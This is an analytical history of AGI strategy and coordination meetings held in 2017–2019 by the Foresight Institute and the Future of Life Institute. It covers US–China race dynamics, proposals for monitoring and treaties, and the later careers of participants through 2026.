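The institute had held a smaller meeting on 10 August 2017, also in San Francisco. Its 22 participants came mainly to discuss when AGI might arrive, because some researchers had begun to expect it sooner. Duettmann recorded estimates ranging from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of zero came from people who thought that civilisation already counts as a superintelligence or that a primitive AGI already existed. Participants gave a lot of weight to dates more than 25 years away, but many also gave a lot of weight to earlier dates, and some took five to ten years seriously.

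They disagreed just as much about when to build AGI, with advice ranging from "never" to "as soon as possible". One argument for speed was that a later AGI would run on more powerful hardware and might improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Another was that a well-meaning project with an early system could use it to stop a hostile one. On the other side, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed automating research through many separate AI services, which might make an autonomous AGI unnecessary.

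Coordination appealed to people on both sides because an agreement to slow down would give developers time for technical safety work. Some researchers thought much of that work had to wait until AGI was close, because only then would anyone know what kind of system they had to make safe.

The 2017 group briefly considered five ways to achieve coordination. Developers could trade data and get used to working together, though Duettmann noted that the open internet might already hold enough data to build AGI. Regulators could sort AI systems into green, yellow and red classes, with self-rewriting systems in the red class. A global council could set rules, as Sam Altman of OpenAI and others had suggested. Everyone could start describing safe AI as a common good. The fifth idea was a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically, which would publish a country's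 secrets if that country broke its promise. The participants saw the resemblance to the doomsday machines of Cold War theory. A bug or a hacker could also trigger the penalty when nobody had cheated.

When the institute surveyed participants about the next meeting, 72% of those who replied wanted it to cover coordination, especially between the great powers. There were 22 participants, so that is at most about 16 people.

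### Who came, and who didn't

The 2018 white paper lists 51 participants. Going by their affiliations, 22 belonged to groups working on AI safety or extinction risks, including six from the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight worked for AI developers, with two each from OpenAI, GoodAI and Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. Ten came from other firms, mostly in software, security or cryptocurrency, seven from other university departments and centres, and three from other non-profits. One person listed no affiliation. About 37 represented American organisations, ten British ones, two a Czech one, and one a university in Hong Kong. Foresight Institute thanked 53 people in its newsletter, adding four names and leaving out two, but the balance of affiliations is the same.

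Nobody on either list worked for a laboratory in mainland China, although the white paper names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as the companies to watch there. Nobody was a serving official of any government either, so no participant could speak for the United States or China. The closest was Jim O'Neill, who had left the US Department of Health and Human Services and by then worked for an investment firm. Several participants knew China well. Jeffrey Ding, who joined remotely, had written a study of Chinese AI strategy, and Joe McReynolds had edited a book on Chinese military strategy.

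Duettmann and colleagues called the meeting "itself a useful exercise in coordination", because safety groups told one another what they were doing and looked for joint projects. This is fair but incomplete. A stable group did form, as 12 of the 22 people from 2017 came back in 2018 and at least 16 of the 2018 participants returned the year after. But this was the easiest coordination available, because most of the people present already agreed about the danger, and the six from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain were staff who could not commit their employers to anything.

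Some of those ties mattered later, though they did not prevent competition. Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI and Jade Leung of the Future of Humanity Institute later took senior posts at the British government's AI Security Institute. Tom Brown of Google Brain co-founded Anthropic in 2021, which added another company to the competition.

### Misunderstandings between China and the West

The white paper repeatedly discusses framing effects, its term for the ways background and vocabulary lead people to see the same problem differently. If Western negotiators define good AI as AI that respects human rights, the Chinese government will probably reject that definition. Duettmann and colleagues suggested looking for definitions of the social good that don't depend on individual rights. They thought the word "safety" might also cause problems, because Chinese listeners could take it as the opposite of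 efficiency, which the paper describes as a core value in China.

The same signal might also carry different weight in the United States and China. An American company that publishes a promise to cooperate gives its rivals some information about its plans, but the authors thought a similar promise in China would mean more if it came from political leaders. On this view, a Western laboratory waiting for a Chinese company to publish its own charter may be looking for the wrong evidence of willingness to cooperate.

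These warnings are sensible, but the white paper doesn't discuss a drawback of its suggestion about rights. A definition vague enough for both governments to accept might permit mass surveillance, which the paper elsewhere treats as a step towards totalitarian rule. It might be easier to leave aside what a good society is and negotiate over how to prevent particular accidents that neither side wants.

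The meeting's report also warned that analysts on both sides exaggerate. It said that translators make Chinese documents sound more dramatic to win attention, the other side responds to the exaggeration, and each side's claims encourage more from the other. Yet the report does the same under its next heading, where it states that China had "severely outspent" the United States on AI. It compares $1.2 billion of American spending in one year, on unclassified programmes only, with $150 billion that China had committed in a five-year plan. Its remark that Asian consumers tend to see AI as "cute" is another example of the problem.

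### Nuclear weapons, rockets and AGI

Duettmann and colleagues based their pessimistic comparison of an AI race with the nuclear and space races on three points.

| | Nuclear race | Space race | AGI race, as they expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Mass death makes an attack unattractive even to the attacker | Losing costs pride and some military advantage | Winning brings profit, and losing might be a catastrophe |
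| Capabilities | So expensive that only governments can realistically take part | Too expensive for companies in the early years | Cost unknown and perhaps very high, but falling, with many possible builders |
| Monitoring | Weapons-grade enrichment differs from civilian work, and satellites can see the sites | Satellites can see the launch sites | Dangerous and civilian work look alike, and nobody knows how much hardware it takes |

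The row on incentives compares the horror of using a nuclear bomb with the attraction of having an AGI. This comparison is weak because governments mostly wanted bombs in order to have them, for deterrence and status, and several countries found that attractive enough to pay for a programme. A fairer contrast is that a bomb earns nothing for its owner, while AI systems make money at every stage of their development. This still supports the original conclusion, since that income gives companies a reason to continue even when no government is pushing them.

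The space race offered a more hopeful precedent. The authors described the International Space Station as a magnet for cooperation, because partners who pool their money can outspend a country that stays out. They doubted that an AGI project would have the same pull, because they thought it possible, though unlikely, that a small group could build AGI with its own resources. Their argument depends on AGI being cheap. If it costs far more than most countries can afford, a joint project becomes more attractive to them, although rich companies and the two largest economies can still pursue AGI alone.

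As one developer approaches AGI, its rivals also have more reason to stop it, and Duettmann and colleagues thought the mere suspicion that it was close might provoke an attack. The leader could promise that its system was safe and would benefit everyone, but it would have great difficulty proving this to an adversary. They saw this danger as a reason to build trust among experts five to ten years before any such crisis. Six years later, Katzke and Futerman made the same fear of attack central to their case against racing.

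The meeting's report also considered a formal treaty. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) had proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, with a global task force to monitor research and enforce the rules. In response, the report quoted the 2017 white paper's concern that a council without real incentives behind it passes resolutions that nobody has to obey. The quoted passage also described hardware as "relatively easy to monitor", unlike software. A page earlier, the report had expressed doubt that anyone could meaningfully monitor AGI developers, and it never reconciled the two statements.

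### Low hopes for governments

The white paper describes a decline since about the 1970s in the US federal government's ability to carry out any policy, citing how few bills Congress passes and how often it misses its own budget deadline. The authors therefore expected Congress, the White House and the courts to "largely ignore the issue". They thought past policy and the personal priorities of a few leaders in the executive branch would determine any action the government did take.

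They thought the Chinese government could act faster than the United States. Many Chinese leaders had trained as engineers, and the government could set up a trial zone for driverless cars within a couple of years, perhaps five years before the United States. But they didn't think acting quickly guaranteed good judgment, citing the nuclear race, in which they thought states had pursued the wrong goals, and the poor record of committees at carrying out long plans.

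The authors therefore put their hopes in individuals. Researchers and companies could agree on good practice before any law existed, refine it, and shun those who ignored it, until governments made it regulation. Leading researchers could refuse to work for a reckless company, and this would hurt it because such people are scarce. The authors also suggested using films to change how officials think, citing *WarGames* and *The Day After* as films that had shaped American culture.

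Duettmann and colleagues raised the main objection to this plan themselves. People follow social norms when little is at stake, and they learn to do so partly by seeing what happens to those who don't. Developers close to AGI would have an enormous amount to gain from ignoring a norm and perhaps no chance to learn from the first mistake. Duettmann and colleagues admitted that disapproval alone would probably be too weak, and they did not know whether researchers outside the West could protest in this way at all.

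### Companies and the incentive to neglect safety

The meeting's report found "not much collaboration" in industry in 2018, apart from several joint papers by Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind and the membership of several large firms in the Partnership on AI. It called for more public commitments, because outsiders can hold a company to a promise it has made openly, and singled out OpenAI's new charter for praise.

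Stuart Armstrong co-wrote both the race model and the white paper. The white paper repeats the model's warning about closely matched teams that know one another's abilities, but Duettmann and colleagues judged that in practice the trust that comes from sharing information would probably matter most.

A less familiar obstacle inside the laboratories was the difficulty of measuring progress on safety. A researcher who makes a system more capable can usually show it with a better score, but one who tries to make a system follow human values has much less to measure, and therefore less to publish or to show an employer or funder. Even organisations founded for safety published a lot of work on capability. The white paper recommended that senior researchers write lists of well-defined safety problems for junior colleagues to solve, and that people present safety as a kind of security, because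 nobody wants to deploy an insecure system. These are among its more practical suggestions because neither requires an agreement with a rival.

### Computer security

The authors called most existing computers "insecurable" because their designs have so many weaknesses that patching them one at a time will never make them safe. Hardware was especially hard to trust, since much of the American supply chain ran through China and an attacker could tamper with a component at any stage. They cited an estimate by the insurer Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the American electricity grid could cause up to $1 trillion in damage.

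Security also affects whether developers can coordinate. If two laboratories agree to pause but a third party can steal their work, the pause gives that party time to catch up. Both laboratories know this when they decide whether to sign. Duettmann and colleagues said that no attempt at coordination can realistically succeed if the participants ignore its exposure to cyberattack.

In 2017 a few participants had instead argued that perfect cyber defences could be harmful. The leading developer might use a cyberattack to slow a rival and gain time for safety work, and if cyberattacks were impossible, only bombs would be left. Others replied that hacking a competitor could itself be destabilising, and the group reached no consensus. The proposal would also give every trailing developer good reason to fear the leader's intentions.

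One remedy was seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which had withstood a full simulated attack. Another was a deadline for the US National Security Agency to disclose the software flaws it had been collecting. The authors were also hopeful about blockchains, because attackers can steal money directly from insecure ones, so only secure ones survive. Since 2017 they had become more doubtful about using smart contracts to bind nations, because no contract covers every case and a program cannot easily make something happen in the physical world. They thought a blockchain might still serve as a record that nobody could secretly alter.

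In 2018, attackers mostly relied on stores of software flaws they had already found. The report predicted that AI software able to look for new flaws while in contact with its target would arrive before AGI. This forecast has held up well, as AI systems have since found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

### Starting with easier problems

The main recommendation was to "encourage early cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes", so that precedents and working arrangements would exist when the stakes rose. GoodAI had proposed a similar sequence for companies in its roadmap, and GoodAI's Olga Afanasjeva co-wrote the white paper. The best worked example was driverless cars. China would face questions of liability and safety first, American officials could learn from its experience, and neither government had a strong reason to want the other to fail.

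Several smaller proposals supported this one. China and the United States could hold technical workshops in each other's countries. Officials could talk in small private gatherings, since large media events tend to promote an adversarial narrative. Governments could let foreign students with doctorates in machine learning stay longer, which would create lasting friendships across borders. Developers could adopt shared benchmarks and teaching materials, and might even compete to build the most predictable and secure systems.

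This plan has the same weakness that the authors saw in social norms. Two countries that exchange data on car crashes learn that each keeps its word when, in the terms of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to defect is small. That is weak evidence of what either will do when military dominance is at stake. The "infrastructure" half of the argument is stronger. Negotiators who have worked together on cars know whom to call, have agreed on some technical terms and have seen how the other side checks a claim. That would save a lot of time in the emergency Dafoe imagined, with 6 to 24 months to negotiate.

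Washington and Beijing eventually took up some concrete issues of this kind, but only eight years after the white paper, when the subject had become superintelligence and the stakes were no longer low. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes Scott Bessent's aims for talks in Shenzhen: shared practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These modest aims could be useful even to governments that distrust each other.

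At the Foresight Institute's 2019 meeting, the researcher Brian Tse applied the recommendation to Chinese AI developers, as Duettmann and her co-authors reported. The institute's *Published report of 2019 AGI strategy meeting* announced another meeting for 20 March 2020 and invited outsiders to apply for the first time. San Francisco went into lockdown three days before that date. The institute has since turned to technical workshops on cryptography, security and AI, held in 2022 and 2023, and to grants in the same area.

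### Did AI become cheap?

The meeting's report said that building AGI might be very expensive, but that costs were falling and the field was becoming "increasingly democratized", with models and rented computing power available to many. A few pages later, it noted that students at good universities could not get anything like the computing power of the top industrial laboratories, which turned out to be a better guide to the next eight years.

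Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that on average, reaching the threshold takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for three months. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the computing alone costs roughly $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A small group might raise that much, but a university department would not.

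The authors were wrong about the most advanced systems, where cost has kept the number of serious competitors low, but they were right about what happens afterwards. Developers in China and the United States publish the weights of capable models (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Reaching a given level of ability also tends to get cheaper over time. A coordination agreement could therefore begin with a few companies, but it would have to specify what they may release, because nobody can recall a published model.

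### Could anyone monitor it?

A run like the one above would draw around 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes, if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling. The largest AI data centres approach a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Such buildings need power lines, cooling equipment and planning permission, and commercial satellites can photograph them. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of the biggest ones.

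Neighbours also notice data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them. It also describes a Senate bill that would make operators disclose their energy and water use. Those figures would help an inspector estimate how much computing a site could do.

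The contrast with nuclear sites and rocket bases has failed in one respect, since the largest AI sites are just as visible from above. The 2017 remark about hardware was closer to the truth than the 2018 table. But satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. The same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a dangerous model, whereas enriching uranium to weapons grade takes recognisable equipment and leaves physical traces. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too confident that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

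Chips can also go missing on the way to a site. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, chips crossed borders despite American export controls, and an inspector could not rely on sales records alone. Anyone monitoring AGI would find the largest projects more easily than Duettmann and colleagues feared, but establishing what those projects were for would be about as hard as they feared.

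### Did Washington ignore it?

In 2018 the Trump administration had dismissed fears about AI as imaginary. In September 2026, with Trump again president, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The race had also become a standard topic in national security. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), RAND predicted that the contest between the United States and China would intensify as AGI came closer.

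The assumption in 2018 that the government would stay out of the way was a poor basis for planning. The narrower claim, that Congress would struggle to act, has held up much better. On 2 December 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the states were passing their own, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Lau and colleagues relate that when Democrats won both houses that November and discussed a special committee on AI, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. The white paper had recommended research on how people who design incentives have incentives of their own, a problem it called "incentivizing the incentivizer."

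The executive branch acted instead, much as the authors had predicted. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A legislative framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission put forward a policy statement on when federal rules override state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these was a statute. A president can easily revoke an executive order, so foreign governments and companies can learn only a little from current US policy about what the United States will do about AI in five years.

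## Two meetings in 2019: Puerto Rico and San Francisco

The Foresight Institute's meetings lasted a day and drew a few dozen people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) worked on a larger scale, and held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists three founders of DeepMind and researchers from Google and Microsoft on the organising committee. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped pay for the event. The organisers invited no journalists, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission.

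The main sessions dealt with economics, law, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an AI could improve itself explosively fast. None was about competition between developers. That December two participants, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI, partly because Musk didn't trust Google and DeepMind to develop AGI alone. Later conferences tried to restrain the resulting rivalry. The conference also led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), tens of thousands of people signed them.

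### The Asilomar principle on races

FLI held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the organisers gathered published opinions on how to manage AI, looked for overlap and surveyed the guests. At the conference, small groups revised the draft principles, sometimes into several competing versions, and everyone then voted on each version. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

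In the Future of Life Institute's published version, the fifth of these principles is titled "Race Avoidance" and reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A team could follow this rule and work as fast as it liked, provided it met the standards. But in 2017 there were no agreed safety standards for AGI, and the principle didn't specify who should write them or check that developers met them.

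In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) collected reactions to the principle for FLI. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be hard to police unless people simply accepted it. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted the field to develop a common culture first, because its researchers came from so many disciplines. Conn asked how teams could check each other's safety work without revealing trade secrets.

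The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety is selfish, and that the only reason to do it is the belief that you will get most of the benefit. In the 2013 race model, however, a team cuts corners if it thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, and it may think so for entirely public-spirited reasons. Such a team is harder to restrain than a greedy one, since it believes slowing down would be irresponsible.

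Signatories also disagreed about what some principles implied, even though each had met the 90% threshold. One principle was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with the wording but worried that it implied AGI was close, which he thought would distract people from job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, took it as a reason to prepare for AI that is as capable as possible. Two developers with these different views could both endorse the race principle and then disagree about whether anything they were building called for restraint.

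Bill Hibbard, who had attended in 2015, complained about the guest list. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he writes that he, David Hanson and Ben Goertzel had recently argued that developers should disclose what their advanced systems are for and how they work. None of the three was invited, and he thinks any of them could have made the case for a strong transparency principle. Goertzel was himself an AI developer who had co-founded OpenCog, an open-source AI project.

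### Puerto Rico, January 2019

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to Puerto Rico for Beneficial AGI 2019, with a workshop on 3 and 4 January and a conference that ran until midday on the 7th. Its *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) has biographies of 135 people, including 14 from DeepMind, six from OpenAI and three from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Most of the others were academics or worked for safety organisations.

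*Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) gives the full programme. On the first day of the workshop, researchers discussed what kind of future they wanted and then presented technical work, such as Victoria Krakovna's on measuring an AI system's unwanted side effects. The second day was about strategy. The conference organisers roughly reversed their approach from Asilomar by polling participants about long-term goals and arranging panels on the points where they disagreed most, including whether to build superintelligence at all, who or what should be in control, and whether an AGI ought to be conscious.

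Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, chaired the session on strategy and governance. Four researchers debated the best way for AGI to emerge and the best early use of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge then gave a talk, *AGI: Racing and Cooperating* (2019). He and Stephen Cave had warned the year before that talk of a race can start one, and his slides show him trying to discuss racing without encouraging it. He described AI in 2019 as many competitions with different and changing leaders, including competitions for research talent and emerging markets. Some of that competition could be useful because it drives innovation.

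Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that an AGI race might be different if there were no room for several winners and the leader could never be caught. He put both points as questions and added that "beliefs matter", since developers who expect a single permanent winner will behave as if there will be one. Ideally, AGI would be a global joint venture, safe and under control, and people everywhere would be convinced they would share in the benefits. He didn't claim to know how to get there, and the questions he left open included what a joint project would look like and what would be "good enough" if the ideal proved impossible.

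Two panels on cooperation followed. The one on governments included Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and Bing Song, who ran the Berggruen Institute's centre in Beijing. The one on companies and universities included Jason Si, deputy general counsel of Tencent, Teddy Collins of DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Si's participation was progress, since no company in mainland China had sent anyone to the Foresight meeting seven months earlier. However, Si also ran Tencent's policy research institute and did not directly oversee its AI development.

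### An hour in charge of an AI company

The role-play on the second morning of the workshop was the closest anyone came to testing how coordination might work. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) introduced it. His slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) sort the factors that could shape AGI into three sets. Development factors include the inputs a project needs, who controls it and how open it is. Deployment factors add how general the system is and where people use it. Landscape factors cover the project's surroundings, such as the number of competitors, international relations and the economy.

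Participants then divided into groups for a scheduled hour of acting out possible futures. One question they faced, according to Cussins in *Strategy Workshop Summary*, was what they would advise "Bob", who leads a company trying to build AGI. Players complained that they had too few tools, even in seemingly powerful positions. They also struggled to act decisively because different sectors, or people within one group, weren't coordinating. Things went better when players set up channels for monitoring and communication, and global players had an incentive to cooperate, both to gain the benefits of the technology and to prevent a catastrophe.

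This is weak evidence about real companies, because the players had no staff, lawyers or budgets and could hardly discover in an hour every option a chief executive would have. People who spend a holiday week discussing AI safety may also cooperate more readily than people who run companies. But the players' frustration still matters somewhat, because a sympathetic group in an invented situation should find coordination easier than real rivals would. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox later presented role-play as a method for both forecasting and education. The educational use seems safer, because a game can teach a future official what it's like to decide under pressure even if it doesn't predict real decisions.

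Cussins listed ten ideas for action from the workshop. They ranged from better media stories about AI to private regulators and anonymous markets for whistleblowing. AI organisations also needed a credible way to show that others could trust them. Developers have since adopted one of the ten, better documentation of models, and now routinely publish long descriptions of their major systems. Researchers at Google were proposing such documentation before the workshop, so FLI deserves little of the credit.

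### San Francisco, June 2019

On 20 June, 53 people met in San Francisco for the Foresight Institute's third AGI strategy meeting. A comparison of the two guest lists shows that 17 of them had been in Puerto Rico. Three worked for DeepMind and one for Google Brain, while OpenAI's only representative, Tasha McCauley, sat on its board. In their report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, Duettmann and colleagues arranged the sessions in five groups:

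| Group | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Geopolitics | Working with Chinese developers; a blockchain for trade; AI and nuclear escalation; computer security |
| Theory | Forecasts of AI progress; when to hold back research |
| Near-term uses | Shared data and equipment; machine learning for farms, factories and medicine |
| Current projects | The list from Puerto Rico; stories about AI for the public; AI agents that put their user first |
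| Cooperative futures | Voluntary cooperation between people and machines; policy for a world of many AI systems |

The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets employees of different companies speak frankly in front of each other. It also means that readers of the summaries know who chaired each session but not whether anyone from DeepMind agreed with what was said.

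Some sessions had only a loose connection with preventing a race. Tom Kalil, a former science adviser in the Obama White House, discussed AI infrastructure, which includes data sets, hardware and standard tests. He treated much of it as a public good, which many people benefit from and few have reason to pay for. One example was the US Department of Defense's collection of over a million undigitised pathology slides. Sharing such things might get institutions used to working together, but the stated aim was to speed up AI. Nobody recorded how this aim fitted with the hope, common at these meetings, that coordination would give safety research more time.

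The session on forecasts, led by Baeo Maltinsky and Colleen McKenzie, recommended "no-regrets" policies, which would be worth having whenever AGI came. This was good advice for people whose forecasts differed by decades, but McKenzie was wrong to write, in support of it, that there was no evidence of anyone correctly predicting the atomic bomb even five years before it existed. In March 1940, more than five years before the first test, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent the British government a memorandum explaining how a uranium bomb could work and what it would do. Governments may therefore get a correct warning and still have trouble telling it from mistaken ones.

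### Proof of training

Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative argued that China and the United States both had a lot to lose from a dispute over chips, since China spent $260 billion on imported semiconductors in 2017, compared with $162 billion on crude oil. He proposed a blockchain to track goods across borders and settle disputes about them. The same system could then record how developers trained their AI.

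Wong called this part "proof of training". Specialised AI chips would run extra calculations while training a model to produce mathematical evidence of what had gone into it. Each properly documented piece of training would earn a digital token. China and the United States would agree on the standards and track how many tokens each developer or country produced. A sudden jump would suggest that one of them was pulling far ahead, perhaps towards AGI, and governments could then pause the work, calm the situation or narrow the gap by other means.

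Wong and the session's rapporteur recognised some of the difficulties. Blockchains are slow and don't scale well, participants would need rewards for joining and penalties for cheating, and nobody knew how large a gap in token production would be tolerable. A worse problem is that a secret project would use chips that don't issue tokens. Even among honest participants, the token count would measure the amount of documented training, not what the resulting system could do. A new method might produce a big advance with no jump in tokens, while a company training an ordinary product on a huge scale would set off the alarm.

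The alarm could also do harm, because a rival that learns the leader has suddenly moved ahead may speed up. The 2018 Foresight report had warned that it might even attack. Proof of training would need an agreement on what to do after a jump, which Wong's session barely covered. The session also used "AGI" for software that would flag suspicious customs declarations, which is a reason to doubt that two governments could agree on when AGI was near.

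Part of the idea has survived without the tokens. In 2023 the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who had been in Puerto Rico, and two colleagues worked out ways for a developer to give an outsider convincing evidence of which data it had used to train a model. An inspector would find that more useful than a count of tokens, but only if the developer had first disclosed that the model existed.

### AI and nuclear escalation

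Jeffrey Ladish's session dealt mostly with AI that already existed or soon would. He considered three military tasks: delivering nuclear weapons, monitoring other countries' weapons, and defending against an attack. He expected AI to matter least for defence, because stopping missiles is difficult. He thought the greatest danger came from better delivery, because faster and stealthier autonomous weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and more reason to strike first. Uncertainty about whether the new weapons worked could also cause trouble, as when the United States built far too many missiles in response to an imaginary Soviet lead.

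Ladish hoped states would develop AI for monitoring and agree to limit its more destabilising uses. Launch-detection systems have raised false alarms that nearly led to disaster, and better software might raise fewer. AI could also help inspectors notice a weapons programme in a country that had promised not to have one.

A sensor good enough to verify an arms-control agreement may also be good enough to find missiles for a first strike. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive an attack. If AI made it easy to follow mobile launchers or submarines, each side would know more about the other but also have more reason to fear a first strike. Ladish's summary predicts that better intelligence "should" reduce uncertainty and doesn't discuss this possibility. False alarms are also a hard problem for machine learning, because nobody has data from a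 real nuclear attack to train on.

Ladish turned to AGI only at the end. He observed that a state might threaten nuclear stability merely by seeming close to a decisive advantage from AGI, a fear Duettmann and colleagues had raised in 2018. Ladish recommended that researchers at companies with serious safety programmes get to know policymakers, who lacked expertise in a technology being developed mostly by private firms.

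### One project or many

In Puerto Rico, Ó hÉigeartaigh had described a single global venture as the ideal. Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller took nearly the opposite view in San Francisco. They wanted many AI systems with different goals to trade and cooperate with people and with one another, so that no single system could take over. They argued that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it solves problems no individual could, and that its voluntary exchanges already reflect human values to some extent. They also thought any attempt to concentrate AI power in one place might provoke a nuclear attack by those left out.

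This arrangement needs extremely good computer security, since exchange between people and machines is voluntary only if neither can break into the other's systems. The three developed the idea in a 2022 book, *Gaming the Future*. They thought their approach might avoid the hard problem of making an AI share human values. That seems too optimistic. Trade protects people while they have something to offer or the power to refuse, and they might have neither once machines could do all the work more cheaply.

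The economist Robin Hanson's session took up some of these worries. His group asked whether competition between AI systems would leave humans with little influence, and how people would live if machines did most of the jobs. One answer was a Windfall Clause, a promise by companies to share enormous profits. Another was insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. The insurer could hold shares in AI companies, but it would have to spread the risk worldwide so that a local insurer didn't fail just when people needed it.

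People who want one joint project and people who want many competing systems can still agree on testing, security and emergency contacts, but they can't easily agree on whether to merge the leading laboratories. The 2013 model supports mergers, but it doesn't cover what the merged team might do with its power.

### What became of the project list

Aguirre reported in San Francisco that the Puerto Rico meeting had produced over two dozen project ideas. By June, three were well developed: an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, a platform for forecasting AI progress, and the Windfall Clause. Others had begun but needed people and money. These included a legal standard for AI agents required to put their user's interests first, an institution to spend the windfall, and a government-funded laboratory modelled on CERN. At least a dozen more had nobody in charge.

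Aguirre wrote that a project needs an idea, a leader, staff, money and an institution to house it. Ideas were plentiful, FLI had a list of over 1,000 potential volunteers, and many institutions by then worked in the field. Money was scarce, but less so than in most charitable work. He concluded that the main shortage was of capable, entrepreneurial leaders.

The forecasting platform fits his diagnosis best. One of the three organisations behind it was Metaculus, a forecasting website that Aguirre had co-founded, so the project had a committed leader from the start. Metaculus is still running and has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and general AI. A shared forecast can help people plan, but the forecast date depends on what counts as general, and developers who expect AGI soon may well decide to hurry.

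The campaign for an autonomous-weapons agreement also had an energetic leader, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Yet in September 2026, more than seven years after the Puerto Rico meeting, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement. According to an FLI notice, they made the appeal at a New York forum, which FLI sponsored with six governments, the Red Cross and others, and they wanted talks to start at a review conference in November. That conference works by consensus, so one military power can block a treaty, and the campaign lacked the consent of states that wanted the weapons.

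The CERN-like centre would also have needed governments. The original plan was an advanced AI laboratory for health, where countries could cooperate on products that nobody would object to. No such centre has appeared. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI research as CERN had done for physics, and the Commission began a pilot scheme in 2025. The scheme is useful support for European scientists, but it gives the leading American and Chinese companies no reason to stop competing.

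Aguirre was probably right about projects that a charity can complete on its own. On other projects, a good leader can write a treaty or design a laboratory but may still have to wait for a government to support it.

### Where the participants went

After their 2018 meeting, Duettmann and colleagues had recommended building a community of experts and decision-makers "who can coordinate quickly if necessary". Many people from the 2019 meetings did reach positions where they might have done so:

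| Participant | Position in early 2019 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei | Manager at OpenAI | Co-founder and president of Anthropic |
| Elizabeth Barnes | Research assistant at DeepMind | Founder of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities |
| Jan Leike | Safety researcher at DeepMind | Joint head of a safety team at OpenAI, then at Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | Head of research at GovAI | Chief technology officer of the British AI Security Institute |
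| Jason Matheny | Member of a US commission on AI and security | White House official, then president of RAND |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur, on OpenAI's board | Left the board in November 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Research affiliate of GovAI | On OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Adviser to OpenAI | On OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 |

The meetings were at most partly responsible for this, because FLI invited people who already had promising careers, and most of them would have met anyway in a field this small. But the table shows that by 2023 members of the same circle worked in competing companies, on a board and in government. Twice that year, they faced a test of whether they could act together quickly.

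OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, FLI published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, who had all been in Puerto Rico in 2019. Musk also signed, in the same month that he registered a new AI company. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

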